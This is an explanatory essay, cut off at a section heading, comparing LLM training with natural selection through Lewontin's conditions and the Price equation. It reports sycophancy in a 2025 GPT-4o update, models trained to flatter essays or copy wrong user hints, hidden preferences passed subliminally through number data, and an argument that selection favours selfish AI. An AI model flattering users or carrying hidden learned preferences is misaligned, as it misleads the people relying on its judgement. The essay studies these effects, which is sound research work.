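# The analogy between evolution and the training of large language models

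## How language models are trained and how natural selection works

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one word or part of a word at a time. Its makers train it rather than writing out how it should answer, and training keeps and strengthens the behaviours that score well. Several researchers have compared this process with natural selection, in which traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. The comparison is most interesting when a trained model behaves in ways its makers never asked for.

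Suppose a student asks a chatbot for its opinion of an essay that has no clear thesis and misreads its main source, and the chatbot calls the essay insightful and almost ready to submit. No programmer wrote a rule telling it to flatter students. Many users encountered similar behaviour in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, the update had generally done well in its standard tests, and the few users who tried it before release seemed to like it.

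When biologists find a trait that nobody designed, they ask what selected for it. Whether that question is also useful for the praise for the essay depends on what happens during training and on what biologists mean by selection.

### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. To write a response, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Every possible response to a prompt, such as a glowing or a harsh verdict on the weak essay, therefore has its own probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training changes these probabilities by changing the parameters.

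The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a very large body of mostly human text and predicts each next token. Suppose that a passage reads "the essay lacks a thesis" and that the model gave the last word a probability of 2 per cent. The error, or loss, is large when that probability is small. An algorithm calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is gradient descent. In symbols,

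θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old),

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and η for a small number that sets the size of the step. After the step, the model might give "thesis" a probability of 2.1 per cent in that context. Each step uses only a random selection of the training data, as *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) notes, and engineers therefore speak of stochastic gradient descent. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* puts the number of small adjustments in the trillions.

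A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The later stages of training that turn it into an assistant are called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through post-training, answered in two sentences.

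Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, written by people or existing models, and train the model to predict those responses token by token. For example, a prompt might contain a student's essay, and the response a teacher's careful comments. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, and only the text differs. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model more often produces answers, particularly answers like those in the collection.

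Qualities such as tact or helpfulness are hard to specify, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. Developers collect these comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model. It usually starts from the fine-tuned assistant's parameters and is modified to output a single number, the reward, instead of text. Training adjusts only the reward model's parameters, leaving the assistant unchanged, until preferred responses tend to receive higher rewards than rejected ones. The reward estimates how people would judge a response they haven't seen, but it doesn't record their reasons, so a comment on an essay might get a high reward because it is accurate or because it is kind.

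In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a common version, GRPO, in which each score counts relative to those of the other responses to the same prompt. Say the assistant writes four comments on the weak essay and they receive rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average is 5, so the update makes the comments that received 6 and 8 more probable and the other two less probable. If all four had received 8, the update would favour none of them. The whole procedure, from the comparisons to the update, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

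Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in a way that bears on the comparison with evolution. A fine-tuning example contains the response the model should give, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces candidate responses and training only grades them.

For some tasks developers do not need opinions, because a short program can check an answer, such as the answer to a sum, against the correct one. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses rules like this where RLHF uses a reward model. No such rule exists for the merit of an essay. Another method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the assistant using pairs of chosen and rejected responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this method needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

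Developers combine these stages in various ways. *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, went through pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. The stages also differ greatly in how much processor time they use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain the underlying model. That share has grown since.

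According to the same textbook, post-training mostly amplifies valuable behaviours that the model already learned in pretraining. One of its examples is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on popular tests rose from 35 to 48 after its developers revised the post-training and kept most of the pretraining the same. This gain is consistent with the textbook's view, but post-training could also have raised the score by teaching the model some new skills.

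### Natural selection and Lewontin's conditions

Natural selection can be much simpler. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the example of two strains of bacteria growing in a broth with more food than they need, where one strain divides faster than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a flask holds a thousand cells of each strain, and that the fast cells divide every 20 minutes and the slow ones every 30. After an hour, the fast strain has doubled three times, to 8,000 cells, and the slow strain twice, to 4,000, so the fast strain's share has risen from a half to two thirds. After another hour, it is four fifths. The share rises because cells inherit their strain's rate of division, and it does so without any cell becoming faster, starving or attacking another.

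Fitness is the biologists' term for expected reproductive success. Over the first hour, each fast cell leaves eight descendants and each slow cell leaves four, for an average of six. The fast strain's share of the population is multiplied by 8/6 and the slow strain's by 4/6. The change in a strain's share depends on its success relative to the average, much as it does for the four comments on the essay.

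Fitness also depends on the environment. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules replicate in a test tube. In an ordinary mixture, the original RNA and a mutant form both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, the mutant took 2.0 minutes to double and the original took 4.1.

Lewontin reduced the principle to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary:

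1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population evolves while these conditions hold. In a 1985 version quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin stated heredity in terms of traits instead (offspring resemble their parents) and called the conditions necessary and sufficient. The bacteria example shows why each condition is needed. If both strains divided at the same rate, neither would gain on the other through selection. The same would be true if a fast cell's daughters were no more likely to be fast than a slow cell's.

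The conditions mention neither genes nor organisms, and Lewontin pointed out that they leave the mechanism of inheritance open, so it makes sense to ask whether a training process meets them. However, very different processes can meet them, including both dog breeding and the evolution of wolves. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich call the conditions minimal criteria and argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, depending, for example, on how faithful the copying is and how far intelligent designers direct the changes. Even if training meets all three conditions, it may resemble dog breeding more than evolution in the wild.

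### What would make the analogy meaningful

People draw the comparison for different purposes. Soubki and colleagues use it to track the side effects of reinforcement learning. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Quanta Magazine that a model's structure makes sense only in light of its training history. Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection among AI systems will favour selfish and dominance-seeking ones, but Boudry and Friederich reply that his argument is not compelling as it stands. The comparison could be useful for tracking side effects and still be a poor guide to whether AI systems will become selfish.

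The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument by analogy as one that cites known similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that some further similarity exists. Darwin argued this way from selection by breeders to selection in nature, and claimed only that the likeness made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree". The known similarities form the positive analogy, and the known differences form the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the better-known system that may or may not have a counterpart in the other. The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced these terms in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse adopted the distinction in her work on analogies in science.

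In both training and natural selection, variants that do better by some measure become more common. This similarity is part of the positive analogy. The way changes arise is part of the negative analogy, because training calculates a gradient to set the direction in which each parameter moves, whereas a bacterium mutates without any prior calculation of benefit. We don't yet know whether training will give models anything like the drives that evolution gave humans, so that question belongs to the neutral analogy.

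Three tests are more useful for judging an analogy than counting similarities and differences, since some similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. An analogy can pass or fail each test separately.

The mathematical test is whether the two processes obey the same equations. Hesse called two systems formally analogous when both are interpretations of one formal theory. For example, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant, so a result about one carries over to the other. The candidate for selection and training is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes. But a shared form can be trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Peter Achinstein's remark that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the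 same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

An analogy passes the causal test if the same kind of cause produces the result in both cases. Hesse required a causal link between the known similarities and the feature in question, and she rejected analogies that break down at an essential point. For example, physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, but Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable because fluid is conserved as it flows and heat turned out not to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers her conditions too strict, because what is essential varies with the conclusion. This seems right for language models, so the analogy has to pass the causal test separately for each claim. The gradient may matter little to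 the claim that rewarded responses become common, but a great deal to a claim about how quickly a new behaviour can arise.

An analogy passes the predictive test if knowledge of one process yields correct predictions about the other that were not already obvious. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he inferred that it would probably attract lightning too, and called for the experiment. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the effect of points, which shows that an analogy can yield good predictions before anyone understands the causes. Analogies can also mislead. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms like tuning forks and searched the spectra of light for musical harmonics, until quantum theory explained the spectra in an entirely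 different way.

The requirement that a prediction be non-obvious rules out many candidates. One is that rewarded responses become more frequent, since reinforcement learning is designed to make that happen. A better candidate is that rewarding one quality in a language model might strengthen others that the reward ignores, as happened with selection in foxes. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats and floppy ears. Soubki and colleagues found an effect of this kind when they rewarded a small model only for correct answers in arithmetic and added a user's suggested answer to each question. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every suggestion in a later test where all of them were wrong. The result agrees with the biology, but the biology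 may not have been needed to predict it, since anyone who noticed that following the suggestions was usually rewarded could have expected the same outcome.

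## What varies, what is inherited and what is selected

Lewontin's conditions describe populations, so the claim that training resembles natural selection is unclear until someone specifies the population. In the flask of bacteria, the population consisted of cells. In the training of a language model, its members could be at least four things: the possible responses to a prompt, the circuits inside one network, the successive versions of one model, or the rival models of different makers. Fitness and heredity mean something different in each case, and a conclusion about one population need not hold for another. For example, flattering responses could become more common during training without flattering models driving candid ones out of the market.

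### Four candidate populations

Soubki and colleagues treat every pair of a prompt and a response as a member of a population, and its probability as its share of that population. The members vary in any trait that a researcher can score, such as how much they flatter. The fitness of a response is the factor by which an update multiplies its probability. If an update raised the probability of one glowing comment on the weak essay from 2 to 3 per cent (unrealistically large numbers), the comment's fitness would be 1.5. Responses therefore meet the conditions of variation and differences in fitness, but they meet the condition of heredity only in an odd way. A comment flatters as much after an update as before because it is the same string of words, not because one comment has produced another that resembles it.

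A circuit is a group of parameters that together do an identifiable job, such as detecting that a user hopes for praise, and so dispose the model to behave in a certain way. Circuits differ in how strongly they influence the output. Training also strengthens some more than others, and the degree of strengthening could count as a circuit's fitness. The parameters preserve the disposition from one update to the next because each update changes them only slightly. But the boundaries between circuits are hard to draw, because the same parameter can contribute to many jobs.

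Biologists have a similar problem with genes. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) reviews Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name and includes his reply. He says that one can count the nucleotides, chromosomes and cells in a human population, but not the genes that matter for evolution. The stretches of DNA that respond to selection overlap and lie inside one another, so there are too many ways to count them.

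Soubki and colleagues did follow some internal features of a small model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's activity into many features, and tracked 15 of its 32,768. An update can change how a model represents a concept, so a feature may no longer measure the same thing afterwards. To avoid this, the researchers trained only the layers above the one they measured, which they say may be impractical in realistic training. Their population was still the set of responses, and the activity of a feature was one more trait in which the responses differed. Circuits grow and shrink without producing further circuits. They resemble a marginal case that Boudry and Friederich mention, in which individuals such as empires grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce.

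Developers also save copies of a model's parameters during training, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint closely resembles the one before it, so heredity looks excellent, but while only one network is in training, there is no population whose members could differ. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) distinguishes reproduction, in which existing individuals produce a new one of the same kind, from the growth of a single individual, and a series of checkpoints looks more like growth.

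Checkpoints would meet all three of Lewontin's conditions if developers branched the training, kept the branch that scored best and branched again from there. For their experiment with suggested answers in arithmetic, Soubki and colleagues trained the same small model under six training setups, three times each. The 18 different descendants had variation and heredity, but nobody chose some of them for further training. Copying a finished checkpoint to thousands of computers would not meet Lewontin's conditions, since exact copies don't differ. Similarly, all red delicious apple trees descend by cuttings from one tree in Iowa, and Godfrey-Smith reports that some biologists would count such a set of plants as a single individual.

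Models from different makers vary. Their fitness could mean how widely people use them or how many later models developers base on them, and successors can inherit parameters, training data, code or just their designers' ideas. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks considers Lewontin's conditions met because there are many AI systems, they differ in fitness, and developers retain and copy some of their features. Boudry and Friederich accept this but point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with slight variations. Developers borrow improvements from one another and sometimes replace a whole design at once, so a new model may resemble a competitor's product more than its own predecessor, which weakens heredity.

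### Heredity without reproduction

Responses are the population that reinforcement learning acts on most directly. They also present the main difficulty for the analogy, because they neither reproduce nor die, whereas a bacterium divides into two cells, each with its own copy of the genes, and cells eventually die. There is only one network, and each update overwrites its parameters. An update makes a glowing comment more probable by changing the parameters that generate every comment, so it also affects comments that the model never wrote during training, including comments on other essays.

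Soubki and colleagues ran a simulation without this sharing of parameters. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each, and it stored a separate number for each of the 8,192 pairs. Each update involved 64 prompts and left the numbers for the other 448 unchanged. A language model cannot store its behaviour this way because there are far too many possible prompts and responses. In the experiment with suggested answers, each update used 16 new questions, but the researchers measured the model's tendency to follow suggestions on a separate set of 512. Where training strengthened the tendency, it did so on the separate questions too, although no response to them had been rewarded.

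A rewarded response helps to cause the similar responses that the model writes later, but it is not their parent in Godfrey-Smith's sense. He defines reproduction as requiring that particular earlier individuals be mainly responsible for the new one. Every update in the arithmetic experiment pooled 128 responses, eight to each question, and anything the model wrote afterwards depended on all of them, as well as on earlier updates and on pretraining. A response with a low score also affects what the model writes later, by making similar responses rarer. Heredity in biology has no counterpart to this, because an organism that fails to reproduce leaves no descendants, so none can inherit a tendency to be unlike it.

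Biologists recognize selection without reproduction. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population of two types, A and B, in which no individuals breed for a time and B individuals die of disease at a higher rate, so the share of A rises. He regards such culling as part of natural selection but not sufficient for it. Like culling, an update to a language model changes the shares of existing types, but it removes nothing. A response whose probability falls to one in a million is still possible. Later training can make it common again, whereas a type that dies out in an animal population is gone unless a mutation recreates it.

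Whether all this rules out natural selection depends on whether selection requires reproduction, which philosophers dispute. Charbonneau (2014), in *Populations without Reproduction*, divides reproduction into multiplication and inheritance. In a population, multiplication provides what he calls generation and inheritance provides memory, and he argues that other processes can provide both without parent-offspring lineages. Training fits this description well, since the model generates fresh responses at every step and the parameters serve as the memory. *From Survivors to Replicators* goes further, with simple models of selection that involve neither heredity nor reproduction. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* treats Lewontin's conditions as one way to produce a broader process that also occurs in neural networks. Godfrey-Smith, in his replies to Dennett and colleagues, instead calls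 it a mistake to see things that do not reproduce as units of selection.

The dispute matters less for the claims that rewarded responses can become more common and that small changes can accumulate over many updates. Both can happen as long as something preserves the results of earlier steps, as the parameters do. The dispute matters more when a trait is explained by the advantage it gave to an organism's ancestors, as when biologists say that hares are fast because slow hares left fewer young. A flattering comment has no ancestors, so its flattery can't be explained this way, although one can still say that training favoured comments like it.

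### How Darwinian each process is

Instead of asking whether a process is natural selection, one can ask how closely it resembles the clearest cases. Godfrey-Smith does this with what he calls Darwinian spaces, in which each population has a position along several dimensions, as on the axes of a graph. In his review of the book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett explains three of the dimensions by what happens when their value is low:

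- Fidelity of copying. If offspring resemble their parents too little, useful traits disappear faster than they accumulate.
- Smoothness of the fitness landscape. The landscape is smooth when small changes in an individual bring small changes in fitness. On a jagged landscape, a population gets stuck with poor arrangements because no path of gradual improvement leads away from them.
- Dependence of success on intrinsic features. If individuals succeed for reasons unconnected with their own properties, the population merely drifts. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of two very similar individuals, one of whom is struck by lightning while the other goes on to have a large family.

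The scheme also covers how much individuals vary and how much they compete to reproduce. The table rates the four candidates on the three dimensions above. These ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Population | Lewontin's conditions | Fidelity of copying | Smoothness | Dependence on intrinsic features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to a prompt | Variation and differences in fitness, but no offspring | Perfect, since the text stays the same | Jagged or smooth in the text, smooth in the parameters | Fairly high |
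| Circuits in one network | Variation and different rates of growth, but no offspring | High over a few updates, though hard to measure | Smooth | Low |
| Checkpoints of one model | Heredity only, unless developers choose among branches | Very high | Smooth | High if developers choose by test scores, otherwise undefined |
| Models of different makers | All three, loosely | Uneven | Less important, since designers can make large jumps | Mixed, since price and publicity also matter |

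Smoothness has two entries for responses because small changes to a text and small changes to the parameters that produce it have different effects. One question in the arithmetic experiment was (36 + 22) × 6, with four options, of which D was correct. Changing the answer from D to A changes one letter but removes the whole reward. Training changes the parameters rather than the text, and a small step in them changes the probabilities of both answers only slightly. Gradient descent relies on this, because the slope at one point is a poor guide to nearby values when a function changes abruptly.

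A response's reward depends on its own wording and the prompt, but the change in its probability also depends on other responses. For example, the 6-point comment on the weak essay would have become less probable if the other comments had scored 7, 8 and 9. A response may also become more probable just because it relies on the same parameters as others that scored well.

For circuits, this dependence on neighbours is hard to avoid. The biologist David Queller describes a similar problem for genes in his review of Godfrey-Smith's book. The best variant of a gene may lose out because it is linked to a bad variant of a more important gene. Queller still considers such a gene subject to selection and treats its neighbours as part of its environment. One could say the same of a circuit, but only after deciding where its boundaries lie. For genes, Queller chooses the smallest site on the DNA that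 varies, often a single nucleotide. The nearest equivalent in a network is a single parameter, which usually does nothing recognisable on its own.

### Distillation as inheritance

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This looks more like inheritance than anything within a single training run does, because one model comes to resemble a separate one. The student receives samples of the teacher's output rather than its parameters, and training adjusts the student's parameters so that it produces similar output. Godfrey-Smith imagined a comparable case in biology, in which organisms send the next generation samples of their proteins instead of the DNA that specifies them.

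Biology has a few cases in which a parent determines the form of its offspring without contributing any matter. A retrovirus such as HIV causes a cell to copy the viral genes into its own DNA, and the cell later makes new virus particles. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same kind misfold in the same way. Godfrey-Smith accepts the retrovirus as a clear case of reproduction but finds the prion very dubious, because it reshapes something that already existed. If the student model has already been pretrained, distillation resembles the prion more than the retrovirus. Distillation might still provide enough heredity for natural selection, because Godfrey-Smith requires only that parents and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations.

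Fine-tuning is meant to make a model imitate its examples, so a student trained on a teacher's flattering responses would be expected to learn to flatter. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that traits can also pass through output that does not display them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues investigated when this occurs in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to love a particular animal, and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every continuation that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. This student never saw the instruction about the animal. The researchers then gave it 50 different prompts, such as a question about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and counted how often its answers named the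 animal.

For most of the fine-tuning they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones, determined by a setting called the rank. Before fine-tuning, the model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so in 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the parameters instead.

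The effect also depended on context. Every fine-tuning example began with a standard instruction introducing the model as Qwen. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test, the student with rank 32 named wolves in only 12.9 per cent of its answers. A preference for dolphins did not pass to the student at all, and the researchers found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, another open model. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel for passing on behaviour. Their explanation may not cover every case, because Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

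In this experiment, one technical setting made the difference between strong inheritance and almost none, whereas an organism's mechanism of inheritance stays much the same from one generation to the next. The experiment involved no selection, because no teacher had more students than another as a result of its traits. Suppose developers tested several teachers, trained new students only on the output of the best, and repeated the procedure with those students as teachers. The models would then vary, differ in how many students they had, and resemble their teachers, so Lewontin's conditions would hold. If the best teacher also had a preference for wolves, that preference could spread even though nobody had selected for it.

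### Model text in later training data

Text that models write also reaches the web, where developers may collect it to pretrain later models. Suppose students post a chatbot's comments on their essays, and post the glowing ones more often than the harsh ones. A later model that learns to predict this text would be trained on a higher proportion of praise than the earlier model wrote. Here responses do multiply, because people copy them. A comment's fitness is the number of its copies that end up in the training data, and the students select among the comments, probably without meaning to.

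Inheritance between models is much looser here than in distillation. Boudry and Friederich call inheritance from older individuals other than direct parents oblique transmission, and they argue that natural selection becomes less effective as lines of descent become tangled. A later model would learn from the text of many earlier models and of far more people, so it would probably not closely resemble any one of them. The experiment with numbers gives little reason to expect hidden preferences to survive such mixing. Each student learned from a single teacher that was a copy of the same model, and the preference still faded when the researchers changed the rank or the context. Open flattery could survive more easily because it is visible in the text.

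Even then, it might not create differences between rival models for selection to act on. If all developers collect the same web pages, their models are all trained on the same praise. All the models could then become more flattering without any one becoming more flattering than the others.

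## The equation that selection and reinforcement learning share

During reinforcement learning, the probabilities of a language model's responses to a prompt rise and fall much as the shares of two strains of bacteria in a population do, although responses have no offspring. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how such changes affect the average of a trait. Biologists have since applied it to subjects including social behaviour, the virulence of diseases and the transmission of culture. Soubki and colleagues arrived at the same equation when they worked out how reinforcement learning changes the traits of a language model's responses.

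### Deriving the equation

Imagine a numbered list of all the comments that a model could write on the weak essay. For comment number i, let

- p_i be its probability before an update,
- w_i its fitness, the factor by which the update multiplies that probability,
- z_i its score for some trait, say 1 if it flatters the student and 0 if it doesn't, and
- Δz_i the change in that score during the update.

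The average trait, Z, is the sum of p_i z_i over the whole list, or Σ p_i z_i. With scores of 0 and 1, it equals the share of flattering comments. After the update, comment i has the probability p_i w_i and the score z_i + Δz_i, so the average has changed by

ΔZ = Σ p_i w_i z_i − Σ p_i z_i + Σ p_i w_i Δz_i.

Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update, which means that the average fitness, Σ p_i w_i, is also 1. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. The first two sums therefore amount to the covariance of fitness and trait. With E for an average over all the comments, weighted by their original probabilities, the result is

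ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

This is the Price equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* multiplies the left side by the average number of offspring, because its w_i is a number of offspring and need not average 1.

The first term is the part of the change due to selection, and the second is the part due to transmission. Biologists need the second term because offspring can differ systematically from their parents. If the largest plants in a field left the most seedlings, but every seedling grew up slightly smaller than its parent, the first term would be positive and the second negative.

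For the comments, the second term is zero as long as the trait is a fixed property of the text. Updating the model doesn't change whether a given comment describes the essay as insightful, so Δz_i is zero for every comment on the list. Soubki and colleagues call these output-level traits. They contrast them with activation-level traits, such as the activity of an internal feature, for which an update can change the same comment's score.

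### A worked example

Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's comments flatter and earn a reward of 1.0, while the rest are plain and earn 0.5. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies a comment's probability by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The factor is 2.718 for flattering comments and 1.649 for plain ones. Multiplying the shares by these factors gives 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.7 × 1.649 = 1.154, which add up to about 1.97. Dividing 0.815 by this total gives a new flattering share of 41.4 per cent.

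The Price equation should give the same result. Dividing the two factors by 1.970 gives the fitnesses, 1.380 for flattering comments and 0.837 for plain ones. When a trait is scored only 0 or 1, its covariance with fitness is the share with the trait times the share without it times the difference in average fitness between the two groups. Here that is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.543 = 0.114, so the share of flattering comments rises by 11.4 points, from 30 to 41.4 per cent.

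Repeating the calculation gives the following course over five rounds, which ends with flattery at about 84 per cent.

| Round | Flattering share at the start | Fitness of flattering comments | Fitness of plain comments | Rise during the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 1.380 | 0.837 | 11.4 points |
| 2 | 41.4% | 1.300 | 0.788 | 12.4 points |
| 3 | 53.8% | 1.222 | 0.741 | 12.0 points |
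| 4 | 65.8% | 1.156 | 0.701 | 10.2 points |
| 5 | 76.0% | 1.104 | 0.670 | 7.9 points |

The reward for flattery stays at 1.0 throughout, but its fitness falls because fitness is relative to the average reward, which rises as flattering comments become more common. Their share grows fastest while both kinds of comment are common. The same is true of genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a favoured gene variant goes from 50 to 56 per cent in one generation, but only from 90 to 92 per cent once it is widespread.

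Rare traits also change slowly. If only 1 per cent of comments flattered at the start, the product of the two shares would be 0.0099 instead of 0.21, and one round would raise flattery to only about 1.6 per cent. Flattery would take ten rounds to pass 50 per cent. A trait that reinforcement learning favours could look negligible early in training and become common later, even though the reward stayed the same.

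The exponential rule is idealised but not arbitrary. Bacteria that divide at a constant rate also multiply exponentially, and the reward corresponds to their growth rate. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) notes that the same exponential weights occur in many optimisation algorithms. According to the online essay *reward is hyperstitional information*, the rule is exact for mirror ascent, a form of reinforcement learning, and PPO, a widely used algorithm, approximates it.

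Ordinary gradient steps favour rare responses even less. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for each possible behaviour. An ordinary gradient step changes each number in proportion to the behaviour's current probability multiplied by its advantage in reward. A natural gradient step, which measures distance by the change in probabilities instead of parameters, changes each number in proportion to the advantage alone. This leads to the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection in which each type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. If flattering and plain comments were the only two responses in such a model, one ordinary step of size 1 would raise flattery from 30 to 34.6 per cent, but if flattery started at 1 per cent, the same step would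 raise it only to 1.01 per cent. Both kinds of step eventually concentrate the probability on the behaviours with the highest reward.

### Trait hitchhiking in trained models

In the worked example, flattery itself earns a higher reward. Soubki and colleagues were more interested in trait hitchhiking, in which traits that the reward does not explicitly target become more or less common because they are correlated with success. They define a trait as a positive hitchhiker over a stretch of training if its average covariance with fitness across the updates is above zero.

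They specialise the derivation for GRPO, which usually divides each response's lead over its group's average by the spread of rewards in the group. If a group contained only the flattering and plain comments of the worked example, a lead of 0.5 would count for about as much as a lead of 5. The researchers calculate a response's fitness directly because it cannot be inferred from the reward. They take responses that the model wrote before an update and divide each one's probability under the new parameters by its probability under the old ones. The covariance of these ratios with the trait scores is the Price estimate of the change in the trait. For comparison, they draw fresh responses from both versions of the model and measure the trait in each.

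Their first test was the simulation in which responses do not share parameters. Each pair of prompt and response had a random hidden quality, and higher-quality pairs were more likely to earn a reward. The researchers also gave some pairs a trait that did not affect the reward. They made the trait more common among high-quality pairs in some versions and less common in others. During 2,000 updates, the trait spread in the first set of versions and declined in the second, although the rewards were identical. The trait could not spread if no pair had it at the start.

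The simulation is small enough for the researchers to calculate the covariance over every pair, and the sum of the covariances exactly matches the change in the trait. Nobody could do this for a language model, so the researchers also tested estimates based on a sample of pairs. The final estimate was within 0.0052 of the true change with at least 64 sampled pairs per update, but was off by as much as 0.0244 with smaller samples.

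The second test was the arithmetic task in which a user suggests an answer. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with hints that were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and also without hints. To measure how much the hints influenced the model, they wrote two versions of each test question with different wrong hints. If the right answer was A, one version might suggest B and the other D, and they compared how often the model answered B in each. The average difference is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

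This measure ended near 0 in the runs with no hints or with hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, and near 1 in the others. For each of the 100 updates, the researchers estimated the covariance from 1,024 responses to each version of the questions, then added up the differences between the two versions. In every training condition, the total was within 0.033 of the change they measured directly.

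The dividing line makes sense because there were four options. Copying a hint that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than guessing, while copying one that is right half the time is twice as accurate as guessing. A model that could do the sums reliably would do better to ignore even the 50 per cent hint. Responses were at most 16 tokens long, which left little room for working, so a larger model with space to calculate might not have learned to copy at 50 per cent.

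For the third test, the researchers followed internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Before training, they chose five features whose activity correlated with right answers, five whose activity correlated with wrong answers, and five controls with almost no correlation. They then trained the model for 20 updates, changing only the layers above the one they measured, so the transmission term was zero. Features in the first group generally became more active and those in the second less active. Across these ten features, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where a slope of 1 would mean they agreed in size. Feature activity levelled off after about three to five updates, but the share of right answers in training kept rising, from 16 per cent in the first few batches to 63 per cent in the last few.

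Soubki and colleagues also repeated this experiment with all of the layers trained, so that the second term of the equation, transmission, also contributed to the change. The size of the transmission term averaged 55 per cent of the size of the total change for features that had been associated with right answers, and only 2 per cent for those associated with wrong answers. The average activity of one feature from the first group fell even though selection favoured it. Over the first three updates, selection raised the average by about 0.10, because responses in which the feature was active became more probable. But the updates also made the feature less active in those same responses, which lowered the average by about 0.15. A few responses dominated the samples behind these estimates, so the researchers measured both terms again on fresh responses, and the signs were the same in all three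 runs. An observer who tracked only the average might have concluded that training selected against the feature.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

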